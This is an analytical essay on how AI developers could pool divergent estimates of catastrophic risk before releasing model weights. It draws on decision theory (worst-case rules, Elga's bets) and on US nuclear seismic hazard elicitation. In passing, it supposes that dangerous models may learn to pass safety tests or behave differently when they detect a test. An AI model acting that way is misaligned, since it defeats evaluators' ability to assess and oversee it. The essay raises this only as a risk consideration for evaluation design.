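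Suppose the group thinks a model has a 90% chance of being safe, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, with a 9.1% risk. The overall risk is 1%, so publishing now is worth +0.33. If a year of testing would show which it is, the group could wait and publish the model only if it is safe. If the delay reduced the gain by a tenth, waiting would be worth +0.75. Publishing immediately would be better only if the delay reduced the gain by more than about 57%.

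This calculation uses ordinary expected value and one probability, so a group doesn't need the worst-case rule to justify waiting. The rule is at most a rough substitute when nobody can estimate how much the group would learn by waiting. A group also doesn't always learn much by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher considered a case where the information arrives whether or not the development goes ahead. If people would learn how criminals use a model only after its publication, waiting a year without further tests would achieve little. Vetted access could then be more useful than a complete stop, because it lets the group learn while it can still change its mind.

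The remaining argument for using the highest estimate is that it can offset shared optimism, and in the earlier model it happened to cancel the bias almost exactly. But the size of the correction depends on how much the developers disagree, which is unrelated to how biased they are. If all five estimate 0.5% because they rely on the same faulty test, the highest estimate is also 0.5%, and the worst-case rule approves the step just as averaging would.

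### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers reject imprecise probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines offering someone two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5, so refusing both is irrational.

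A person who puts the chance of rain at a precise figure never refuses both bets, because the first is worth taking if the chance is below 60% and the second if it is above 40%. But if the person's probability is the whole range from 10% to 80%, each bet is good at one end of the range and bad at the other. A permissive rule such as Levi's then allows the person to refuse each bet in turn. The worst-case rule, applied to one bet at a time, requires the person to refuse both, because their worst expected values are −$5 and −$7.50.

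Elga considers several repairs. Using the midpoint of the range, 45%, would prevent the mistake, but then the person might as well have had a precise probability all along. Elga thinks a rule against refusing both bets in sequence also fails, because someone who cares only about money faces the same possible gains and losses from the second bet whether or not they refused the first.

Elga later accepted that the worst-case rule escapes this argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) explains that someone who looks ahead will see that accepting the first bet leads them to accept the second, because the pair guarantees $5. A commenter on *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a forum post about the paper, similarly points out that someone who knows both bets are coming is choosing among four combinations. Bradley and Steele (2014) also defend the permissive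 rules, arguing in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

Developers can avoid Elga's trap by judging connected steps together. For example, they might think it too risky to publish a model that finds software flaws, and wasteful to fund an expensive programme to repair those flaws, if they judged each step alone, but everyone might accept the two together. A contract can hold the companies to both steps, which answers Elga's worry that a lone gambler has no reason to stick to a plan.

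The worst-case rule has another drawback that matters more here. Elga notes that it can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose F and G both put a risk at 1%, and an upcoming test is equally likely to give a pass or a fail. F thinks a pass would lower the risk to 0.2% and a fail would raise it to 1.8%. G thinks the reverse, because it suspects that dangerous models have learned to pass. Without the test, the highest estimate is 1%, so the group publishes, for an expected value of +0.33. After the test, one developer will put the risk at 1.8% whatever the result, so the group will refrain and get nothing. The group would therefore give up almost a third of the prize to prevent the test, even though either developer would welcome it if deciding alone.

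Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, examine this conflict between imprecise beliefs and the principle that nobody should pay to avoid free evidence. The conflict weakens the link between the worst-case rule and the option value of waiting, since waiting is valuable only if the group can use what it learns. F and G could limit the damage by committing before the test to the plan with the best worst case, which is to publish regardless of the result. This would at least preserve the +0.33. They would do better to agree on what a pass means before running the test.

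### One outlier and many developers

Under the worst-case rule, E's estimate alone determines the result. A to D could all lower theirs to one in a million without changing it. E might know something important, might have misplaced a decimal point, or might be exaggerating to delay a rival.

This reverses the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a Norse myth, in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, and Baldr stays where he is. Their principle of conformity therefore applies to *blocking* an initiative alone as well as to taking one, and gives no support to following the most pessimistic developer. (Whether each company should have a formal veto is a separate question, about who decides and not about what to believe.)

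The rule also becomes stricter as the group consults more developers. The following figures assume that each developer's error has a standard deviation of 1.5 in log odds and that the true risk is 0.3%, which is low enough to make the step worth taking.

| Developers consulted | Chance of a wrong stop, independent and unbiased errors | Chance of a wrong stop, shared bias of −1 and correlation of 0.6 |
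|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 53% | 13% |
| 20 | 95% | 25% |

If their errors are independent, a group of twenty developers would almost never approve this step, even though together they know far more about it than a single developer does. The rule blocks much less when developers share the same optimism and their errors are correlated. The objection is therefore serious for a large, varied panel, but weaker for five companies that hire from one another and run similar tests.

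One response to both problems is to count only estimates that meet a standard of reliability. Elga describes such a rule, by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. It assigns each probability a degree of reliability, discards the probabilities that aren't reliable enough, and applies the worst-case rule to the rest. This would exclude an estimate with a misplaced decimal point. But somebody has to set the standard, and a panel of optimists could easily set it just high enough to exclude E's estimate.

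### What delay costs

If the true risk is 0.3%, the step has an expected value of +0.80, which the group loses by wrongly refusing it for good. Wrongly approving a step with a 3% risk brings an expected loss of 1.01. The two mistakes are about equally bad, despite a possible loss of 66, because catastrophe is unlikely in both cases. Wrongful approval becomes much worse than wrongful refusal only when the true risk is far above the threshold, as it would be at E's 10%.

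A refusal can also cause irreversible harm. If a model would help researchers develop a vaccine a year earlier, releasing it later won't help the people who died during the delay. And if a company outside the agreement will publish similar weights next year, the group's refusal avoids only one year of risk and gives up one year of benefits. These effects belong in *B*, *L* and the value of waiting, and a group that leaves them out will underestimate the downside of refusing.

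### Whether unilateral action has mostly been good

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends independent action on historical grounds, with examples including Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape; and Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. It also draws on Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that it isn't clear their principle would have had good effects if everyone had followed it throughout history. In their 2013 working paper, they call it embarrassing that the principle could imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

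Bostrom and colleagues offer several explanations. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who did harm. The curse may also have been useful because it offset far too much conformity, and removing it could then make things worse wherever that conformity persists. Or humanity may have been lucky. If a long run of good results all depended on science turning out to be beneficial, it is closer to one winning bet than to hundreds, and so is weaker evidence than it seems.

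Most of the historical examples also did not involve taking an irreversible step. Other people could test Galileo's and Semmelweis's ideas and reject them if they were wrong. Another of the post's heroes, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983. His judgement helped prevent an irreversible step, so his case does little to support companies that want to take one. Publishing model weights is more like what the American magazine *The Progressive* did in the late 1970s, when it worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and printed it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether that was wrong.

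Even according to the post, some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution. Its evidence is a good reason not to apply the worst-case rule to research, criticism or ordinary products, where a mistake can be corrected. But a few centuries of mostly successful dissent are weak evidence about the risk of an irreversible step that could kill millions of people. One commenter suggested that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is good advice for developers, who should each form their own estimate without deferring to the others, and then leave the decision to the group.

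### Rules between the average and the maximum

Several rules keep some of the caution without letting one developer decide.

If the group acts on the second-highest estimate, D's 2%, it refrains because that is above the threshold. E's 10% no longer matters, so a clerical error or an exaggeration by one company can't stop a step that everyone else accepts. The decision is also easier to revise. Evidence that divided the odds of catastrophe by 1.35 would bring D's estimate down to the threshold, whereas E's would need evidence more than five times as strong. However, the group may ignore a real danger that only one developer has seen.

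With a panel of twenty, the group could act on an upper quantile, such as the value that 80% of the estimates fall below. Unlike the maximum, this doesn't tend to rise as the panel grows. It is less useful with five developers, because the result depends on how the organiser interpolates between D's 2% and E's 10%.

The group can have an outside assessor ask E what supports its estimate, and act on that estimate only if the assessor finds a specific reason for it, such as a failed test or a plausible route to harm that the others missed. This keeps the group from acting on unsupported alarm. But it puts the burden of proof on the wrong side if the optimists' evidence is just as thin, so A should have to justify its 0.1% estimate in the same way. The assessor should also accept a well-supported argument that the tests have a gap, since nobody can produce test results for a danger that the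 tests overlook.

The developers could let the highest estimate delay the step until a review date, say six months away, but not block it indefinitely. Before the review, they run the test that E thinks is most likely to change its mind. At the review, they proceed if the highest estimate has fallen below the threshold. Otherwise, they decide using the arithmetic mean of the estimates.

E's odds of 1 to 9 have to fall to 1 to 66, so the group needs a test result at least 7.3 times as likely if the step is safe as if it would lead to catastrophe. If a safe model would pass the chosen test 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10%, a pass divides the odds by nine and lowers E's estimate to 1.2%. If the others accept the same interpretation, every estimate is then below the threshold and the step can go ahead. A pass on a weaker test, which a dangerous model would pass half the time, divides the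 odds by only 1.8. E's estimate falls to 5.8% and the arithmetic mean to 1.57%, which is still just above the threshold, so the group refrains.

For five developers, the delay with a review date is probably the best of these rules. It makes the group take a lone warning seriously while they can still act on it, and it gives E a reason to name evidence that would change its mind. It works only if the companies choose the test and agree on how to interpret the result before they see it. They also need to limit the number of extensions in advance, because repeated six-month delays would amount to a permanent block.

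### Signs that the rule is too strict

The worst-case rule is probably too strict when the panel is large, its members' errors are mostly independent, and the group would learn little from further delay. It would also be too strict for a step that the group can take in small, reversible stages.

An organiser could notice this from the group's decisions. If adding five developers turns approvals into refusals, even though none of them brought new evidence, the size of the panel is causing the refusals. Another warning sign is that the highest estimate always comes from the same company and barely changes after tests that the company had called informative. The organiser could also count the refused steps that would have been approved using the arithmetic mean, and have the assessor look into them.

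Outcomes provide a slower check. Companies outside the agreement may take steps like those the group refused, and E can predict the results. If E puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% for each step, the absence of a catastrophe would become surprising only after about 29 independent cases. Lesser harms are again quicker to test. If E expects half of such publications to lead to a serious attack within a year, there would be only a 3% chance of five in a row without one. If that happened and somebody had been looking for attacks, the group would have good reason to stop letting E's estimate decide.

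## How nuclear regulators pool rival estimates of earthquake hazard

In the 1980s, American nuclear regulators faced a problem like the one Developer E poses. One of five experts on earthquake shaking gave estimates so high that they raised the average hazard at many reactor sites. A rival study of the same sites reached much lower averages. Regulators and utilities responded by developing a common procedure for pooling expert estimates, which they have used and revised for almost 30 years.

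### What the experts were estimating

A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis gives the chance that the ground at a site will shake harder than a stated level within a year. Analysts divide the surrounding region into areas and calculate

λ(*a*) = ν₁*q*₁(*a*) + ν₂*q*₂(*a*) + …

Here ν is the yearly number of earthquakes in an area above some minimum magnitude, and *q*(*a*) is the chance that one of them shakes the site harder than level *a*. The sum, λ(*a*), is the yearly rate of such shaking. If only one area matters, it has one such earthquake every 20 years, and one in 500 of these is strong and close enough to shake the site harder than *a*, then the rate is one in 10,000 a year, or a chance of about 0.5% over 50 years.

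More knowledge would not remove all the uncertainty. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997), in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, imagine having thousands of years of earthquake records for one site. Experts would then agree on almost everything, but nobody could predict next year's strongest shaking. The formula already includes this randomness. Pooling deals with the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, which leads experts to put different numbers into the formula.

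### Livermore and the utilities

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government laboratory, to study 69 nuclear plant sites east of the Rocky Mountains. The NRC also recommended that the industry do an independent study, and a group of utilities paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) to cover 56 of the sites. According to Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, Livermore questioned 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur, and five on how strongly they shake the ground. EPRI used six teams of geoscientists to assess earthquake locations and frequency, and its analysts chose and weighted three models of ground shaking.

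Both groups published in 1989. Their mean estimates differed widely at most sites, but their medians were much closer. The US Department of Energy examined the gap in its *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), which it wrote for its own nuclear sites. It found that the studies shared some experts and many inputs, and differed mainly in how they had assessed uncertainty.

Part of the gap came from one member of Livermore's ground-motion panel, known as Expert 5, whose model had the most effect at sites on rock. One reviewer of the department's draft estimated that including Expert 5 raised the ground acceleration derived from the two studies by about 25 to 40%. The department left Expert 5 out. Livermore later questioned its experts again, and Expert 5 changed the model.

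Livermore's questions had also caused trouble. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes occur with the Gutenberg-Richter relationship,

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*,

where *N*(*m*) is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude *m*. (The *a* here is a constant, not a level of shaking.) Livermore had asked each expert for *a* and *b*, and then for the uncertainty in each. Suppose an expert thinks *b* could be wrong by 0.2. With *a* held fixed, that error changes the rate of magnitude 7 earthquakes by a factor of 25. It also changes the rate at magnitude 4 by a factor of six, although people have counted those earthquakes and know the rate fairly well. If the expert starts from the known rate at magnitude 4 instead, the same error in *b* changes the rate at magnitude 7 only fourfold.

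In the new interviews, Livermore showed the experts curves drawn from the historical record and asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes. The experts' preferred rates hardly changed, but their ranges narrowed a lot. The narrower ranges and the new ground-motion estimates together cut the mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30 for shaking of 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. Sobel attributes a factor of about five to the new earthquake rate estimates alone.

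A mean can fall this far without any change in the best guesses because of the shape of the distribution. Livermore's hazard estimates were roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms followed a normal distribution. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. With a median of 1 in 50,000 and a σ of 2.5, the mean is about 1 in 2,200. If σ falls to 1.5, the mean falls to about 1 in 16,000. Developers who submit ranges would have the same problem. If Developer C's best guess is 1% and its range has a σ of 1.5, its mean is about 3%, so a badly worded question about the range could matter as much as the choice of pooling rule.

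### The committee's procedure

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its seven members, who wrote the 1997 report, included a manager at Pacific Gas & Electric, the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Some of the sponsors wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it decided that a better method for future studies would be more useful.

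The committee is best known for concluding, in its report's abstract, that differences between hazard studies come from procedure and not from science. In the rest of the report, Budnitz and colleagues write more cautiously that both the inputs and the procedures contributed to the gap, and that nobody had found a completely satisfactory explanation. They did not examine the old studies for specific errors, so the case for blaming procedure is weaker than the abstract suggests. Livermore's second round of interviews is probably better evidence, because changing the questions changed the answers so much.

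The committee defined four levels of study.

| Level | Who weighs the evidence | How other experts contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A technical integrator | Through their published work |
| 2 | A technical integrator | The integrator also questions them |
| 3 | A technical integrator | They also debate one another at workshops |
| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a facilitator who also integrates their views | They debate, and each panel member gives formal estimates |

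One project can use different levels for different questions. In the committee's example, engineers assessing a bridge in Illinois use Level 1 for most of the work and hold Level 3 workshops only on the disputed evidence of very large prehistoric earthquakes in the area.

The committee thought many earlier studies had gone wrong because the experts' roles were unclear. A proponent argues for one hypothesis. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including any of their own. An integrator turns the result into one probability distribution and has to defend it. The same person may fill more than one role, but not at the same time. Evaluators who insist on giving all the weight to their own model have become proponents, and the facilitator can remove them under rules agreed in advance.

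Members of a Level 4 panel first give their own views, then the distribution they think would represent the whole informed scientific community. The committee expected far more agreement on the second. At its trial workshops, experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could have only one, but they gave very similar answers when asked to spread weights across all the models. As in Delphi and IDEA, nobody has to accept a colleague's view of the science, but a named integrator is responsible for the pooled result, whereas those methods would use a formula.

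### Equal weights and the lone pessimist

Budnitz and colleagues hoped that integrators could usually weight experts equally, because a regulator will find it hard to defend a ruling on which expert is best. But they said the experts should be equally credible and should have seen the same data and models, and the panel should be a fair sample of the wider community. Otherwise, one indefensibly high probability can swamp the others and produce a result that nobody, including the expert who gave that probability, believes represents the community.

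They show how an integrator could reduce such an expert's weight. On a panel of *n* people with one dissenter, the integrator imagines adding *n* − 1 more experts whose views match those of the other members. The dissenter's view then gets a weight of 1/(2*n* − 1), and each of the other views gets 2/(2*n* − 1). For Developers A to E, this would cut E's weight from 20% to 11% and the pooled risk from 2.72% to 1.9%, so the group would still refrain. If only one informed person in 100 agreed with E, the pooled risk would be 0.99% and the group would go ahead. The decision again changes when E's weight is 6.6%, or about one person in 15.

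To follow this procedure, developers would therefore need to find out how many informed people outside the five companies share E's view. The high average from the 272-person Delphi panel suggests there could be many, although its members used a much broader definition of catastrophe.

The committee counts an expert as an outlier only if the expert gives an unusual estimate and cannot support it with data or reasoning that satisfies the facilitator and the rest of the group. It adds that integrators need not down-weight an unusually *low* estimate, since it barely affects the mean. This saves time in any one study, but over many studies it means that integrators mostly question experts with high estimates, and each correction lowers the pooled estimate.

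### From a community's views to defensible ones

The NRC issued practical guidance on Levels 3 and 4 in 2012 and a fuller version, NUREG-2213, in 2018. The aim in the 1997 report was to capture the views of the informed community. By 2018 this had changed, and the NRC now asks for the "center, body, and range of technically defensible interpretations". Under the newer wording, E's 10% would count if the evidence could support it, even if few people agreed. An integrator would need to judge which views are defensible instead of estimating how many people share them. This gives an optimistic integrator more room to exclude E.

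Studies at every level must document their work well enough for others to reproduce it. Independent reviewers follow the project from the start and can object while it can still be changed. The review isn't complete until they write a closure letter.

The NRC also has a method for deciding when an old study needs replacing. Analysts first do a quick Level 1 study with the new information and compare its results with the old study's. They can then keep the old study, revise one part, adapt a regional study to a particular site, or start again.

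The two sides in the original dispute eventually worked on one model. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, the Department of Energy and the NRC released a shared model of earthquake sources after four years' work. It replaced the models that industry and government had used since the late 1980s. The three organizations chose Level 3 for it, so even a study this important did not need the most elaborate procedure.

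### Mean or median

The table shows some of Livermore's revised estimates for three sites, as yearly chances of exceeding two levels of shaking.

| Site | Shaking | Median | Mean | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 0.25g | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 4.4 |
| Arkansas | 1g | 1 in 6.0 million | 1 in 580,000 | 10 |
| Bellefonte, Alabama | 0.25g | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 2.2 |
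| Bellefonte, Alabama | 1g | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 650,000 | 5.4 |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | 0.25g | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 3.1 |
| Big Rock Point, Michigan | 1g | 1 in 8.5 million | 1 in 870,000 | 9.9 |

Experts disagree more about rarer shaking, so the choice between mean and median matters more for it. The mean of the estimates from developers A to E is 2.7 times the median, a ratio well within the range for these sites.

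Regulators at first preferred the median. The Department of Energy used it in 1992 because it was the most stable figure across the two studies. NRC's *Issue 199* describes how the NRC also used the median for new plants in the central and eastern United States. The NRC set the design earthquake for these plants at a median probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, a figure it took from the design earthquakes of 29 existing sites. In 2007 it introduced an alternative method that uses the mean.

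In 2005, specialists debated in the journal *Earthquake Spectra* whether to use the mean of the rival estimates or a percentile. Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro defended the mean because it gives the expected yearly rate, so it accounts for the chance that the pessimists are right. Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer objected that a few unlikely models can determine the mean at very low probabilities. They preferred that decision makers openly choose a percentile, such as the 85th, based on how cautious they want to be.

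The objection still applies. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, which presents results from the 2023 American national model, warns that average hazard "can be dominated by outlier branches". Each branch is one combination of assumptions. The maps also show the percentile at which the mean falls in each place. An organiser could calculate the same percentile for the estimates from Developers A to E, where the mean is higher than four of the five.

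Early on, regulators valued the median partly for its stability, but a stable figure can still be wrong.

### Where the procedure has struggled

Large studies are slow and expensive. The committee expected important ones to cost a million dollars or more in the 1990s, and the shared source model took four years.

Pooled estimates can also be physically impossible. In the late 1990s, the Department of Energy used SSHAC-style expert elicitation for Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste repository in Nevada (Stamatakos 2017, *Yucca Mountain Seismic Hazard Analysis*). Because the waste stays dangerous for so long, analysts extended the hazard curves to probabilities as low as 1 in 100 million a year. Scientists led by Joe Andrews of the US Geological Survey later calculated that, given the stress the rock can carry, the ground at repository depth could not move faster than about 3.6 metres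 per second. The pooled mean exceeded that limit at probabilities below 1 in a million a year. A lognormal distribution of shaking has no upper limit, so the curve keeps rising unless analysts add one.

PEGASOS, a Level 4 study of Switzerland's four nuclear power plant sites, involved 21 experts and ended in 2004. It gave higher hazards than earlier assessments, with very wide ranges. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, argued in a 2005 critique that the study's method of combining expert opinions had inflated the hazard. His employer would have benefited from a lower figure, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. The plant owners then paid for a refinement project that ran until 2013 and collected new measurements at the sites. The Swiss regulator accepted much of that work but substituted the national seismological service's model of earthquake sources,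 so even two rounds of the procedure did not produce a result that everyone accepted.

The American studies also shared errors, which their agreement hid. By 2004, preliminary work suggested that the yearly chance of exceeding the design earthquake at the 29 reference sites was 6 or 7 in 100,000, up from an earlier estimate of 1 in 100,000. The NRC attributed the increase mainly to better models of ground motion. If the later figure is right, the earlier one was too low by 1.8 to 1.9 in log odds, slightly more than the bias that analysts estimated for the space shuttle.

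Something similar happened at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. *SRS Bedrock PSHA Design Basis Justification* (2005), by WSRC, the contractor that ran the site, found that new hazard estimates exceeded the design values based on both Livermore's and EPRI's work. One reason was that newer models assumed more frequent earthquakes near Charleston, a difference that no weighting of the two older studies would have corrected.

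Diablo Canyon shows how missing data can create a blind spot. Experts can allow for unknown faults in a general way, but they can't model a particular fault until somebody finds it. Oil geologists published evidence of the Hosgri fault, a few kilometres offshore, in 1971, when Pacific Gas & Electric was already building the plant. The company later ran a long research programme there, which helped develop the continuous peer review that SSHAC adopted. It found another fault, even closer to the plant, in 2008, and completed a Level 3 study in 2015.

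Observed earthquakes provide only a weak test of the pooled figures. In August 2011, a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Virginia shook the North Anna nuclear plant harder than its design earthquake at some frequencies, though the plant shut down safely. If 69 eastern sites had each operated for 30 years by then, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that shaking would exceed the design earthquake, the chance of this happening at any of them would have been only 2%. At 6.5 in 100,000, it would have been 13%. The event was therefore about six times as likely under the higher figure, but it is a single event and provides almost no information about shaking with a yearly chance of one in a million.

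Seismologists can test parts of the calculation more often. For example, USGS's *Ground motion and seismic hazard in the central and eastern United States* (2023) compares newer ground-motion models with recorded shaking. Most of these records come from smaller earthquakes, so the test is weakest for the large ones that matter most.

### Conditions that AI developers lack

| | Earthquake hazard at US nuclear sites | Catastrophic risk from an AI developer's step |
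|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Federal siting rules require an analysis of the uncertainty | The leading developers' own frameworks don't require a probability of catastrophe |
| Data | Experts can work from the same earthquake catalogues | Companies keep many test results and incidents secret |
| Model | Known relationships link small earthquakes to large ones, and magnitude and distance to shaking | Nobody has established how minor incidents relate to catastrophes |
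| Records | Decades of instrument readings and about 300 years of history | A few years of incidents, mostly from models that companies have since replaced |
| Experts' interests | Most experts do not own the plant, though utilities fund some studies | Many of the best-informed people work for the company taking the step |

The lack of a physical model is probably the hardest problem in applying these methods to AI. If earthquakes become ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude, a region with ten earthquakes a year of at least magnitude 4 should have one of at least magnitude 7 about every hundred years. Counts of small earthquakes therefore help seismologists estimate how often large ones occur. AI developers can count the times a model exceeds its permissions, but they have no comparable formula for turning that count into a probability that millions of people die.

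Unlike an earthquake, a model may behave differently when it detects a test, and people who misuse AI change their methods when safeguards improve. The developer can also change the hazard itself by retraining the model, whereas a utility can only strengthen the plant or build it elsewhere.

Funders' interests could also have affected the earthquake estimates. The utilities paid for the study with the lower mean hazard, and the government paid for the one with the higher. But the two studies shared experts, and Livermore's figures fell after it improved its interviews with experts, so the funding may have had little to do with the gap. The rival groups could examine each other's assumptions in detail, whereas AI companies would have to do so through an assessor.

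### What they could copy

AI developers could separate these roles without a law requiring it or a physical theory of the risk. The developer that wants to publish its model's weights could act only as a proponent, presenting its tests and answering questions, while the other companies and outside scientists act as evaluators. This would keep the developer's knowledge in the discussion without giving it a say in the pooled estimate. Its rivals also have a stake in the outcome, so at least some evaluators should come from outside the industry.

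Developers could also adapt the division between regional and site studies. They could jointly study the questions that apply to all of them, such as how often criminals succeed in misusing published weights, and update the answers every few months, because a four-year study would be out of date before anybody used it for a particular AI model. When one company planned a release, evaluators would only need to refine the shared study with tests of the new model. They could save a full Level 4 study for the questions that could change the decision.

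Continuous peer review would suit evaluators such as METR, which already have people inside some companies. METR's pilot allowed participants to leave silently. Requiring a closure letter would expose such exits, because under the SSHAC rules a study without the letter is visibly unfinished.

An unfinished study matters to a utility because the utility needs the regulator's approval. AI developers could create a similar obligation by signing a contract not to publish a model's weights until the reviewers have signed off. The contract would bind only the companies that joined it, whereas a nuclear regulator can refuse a licence to any company, including one that never agreed to the procedure.
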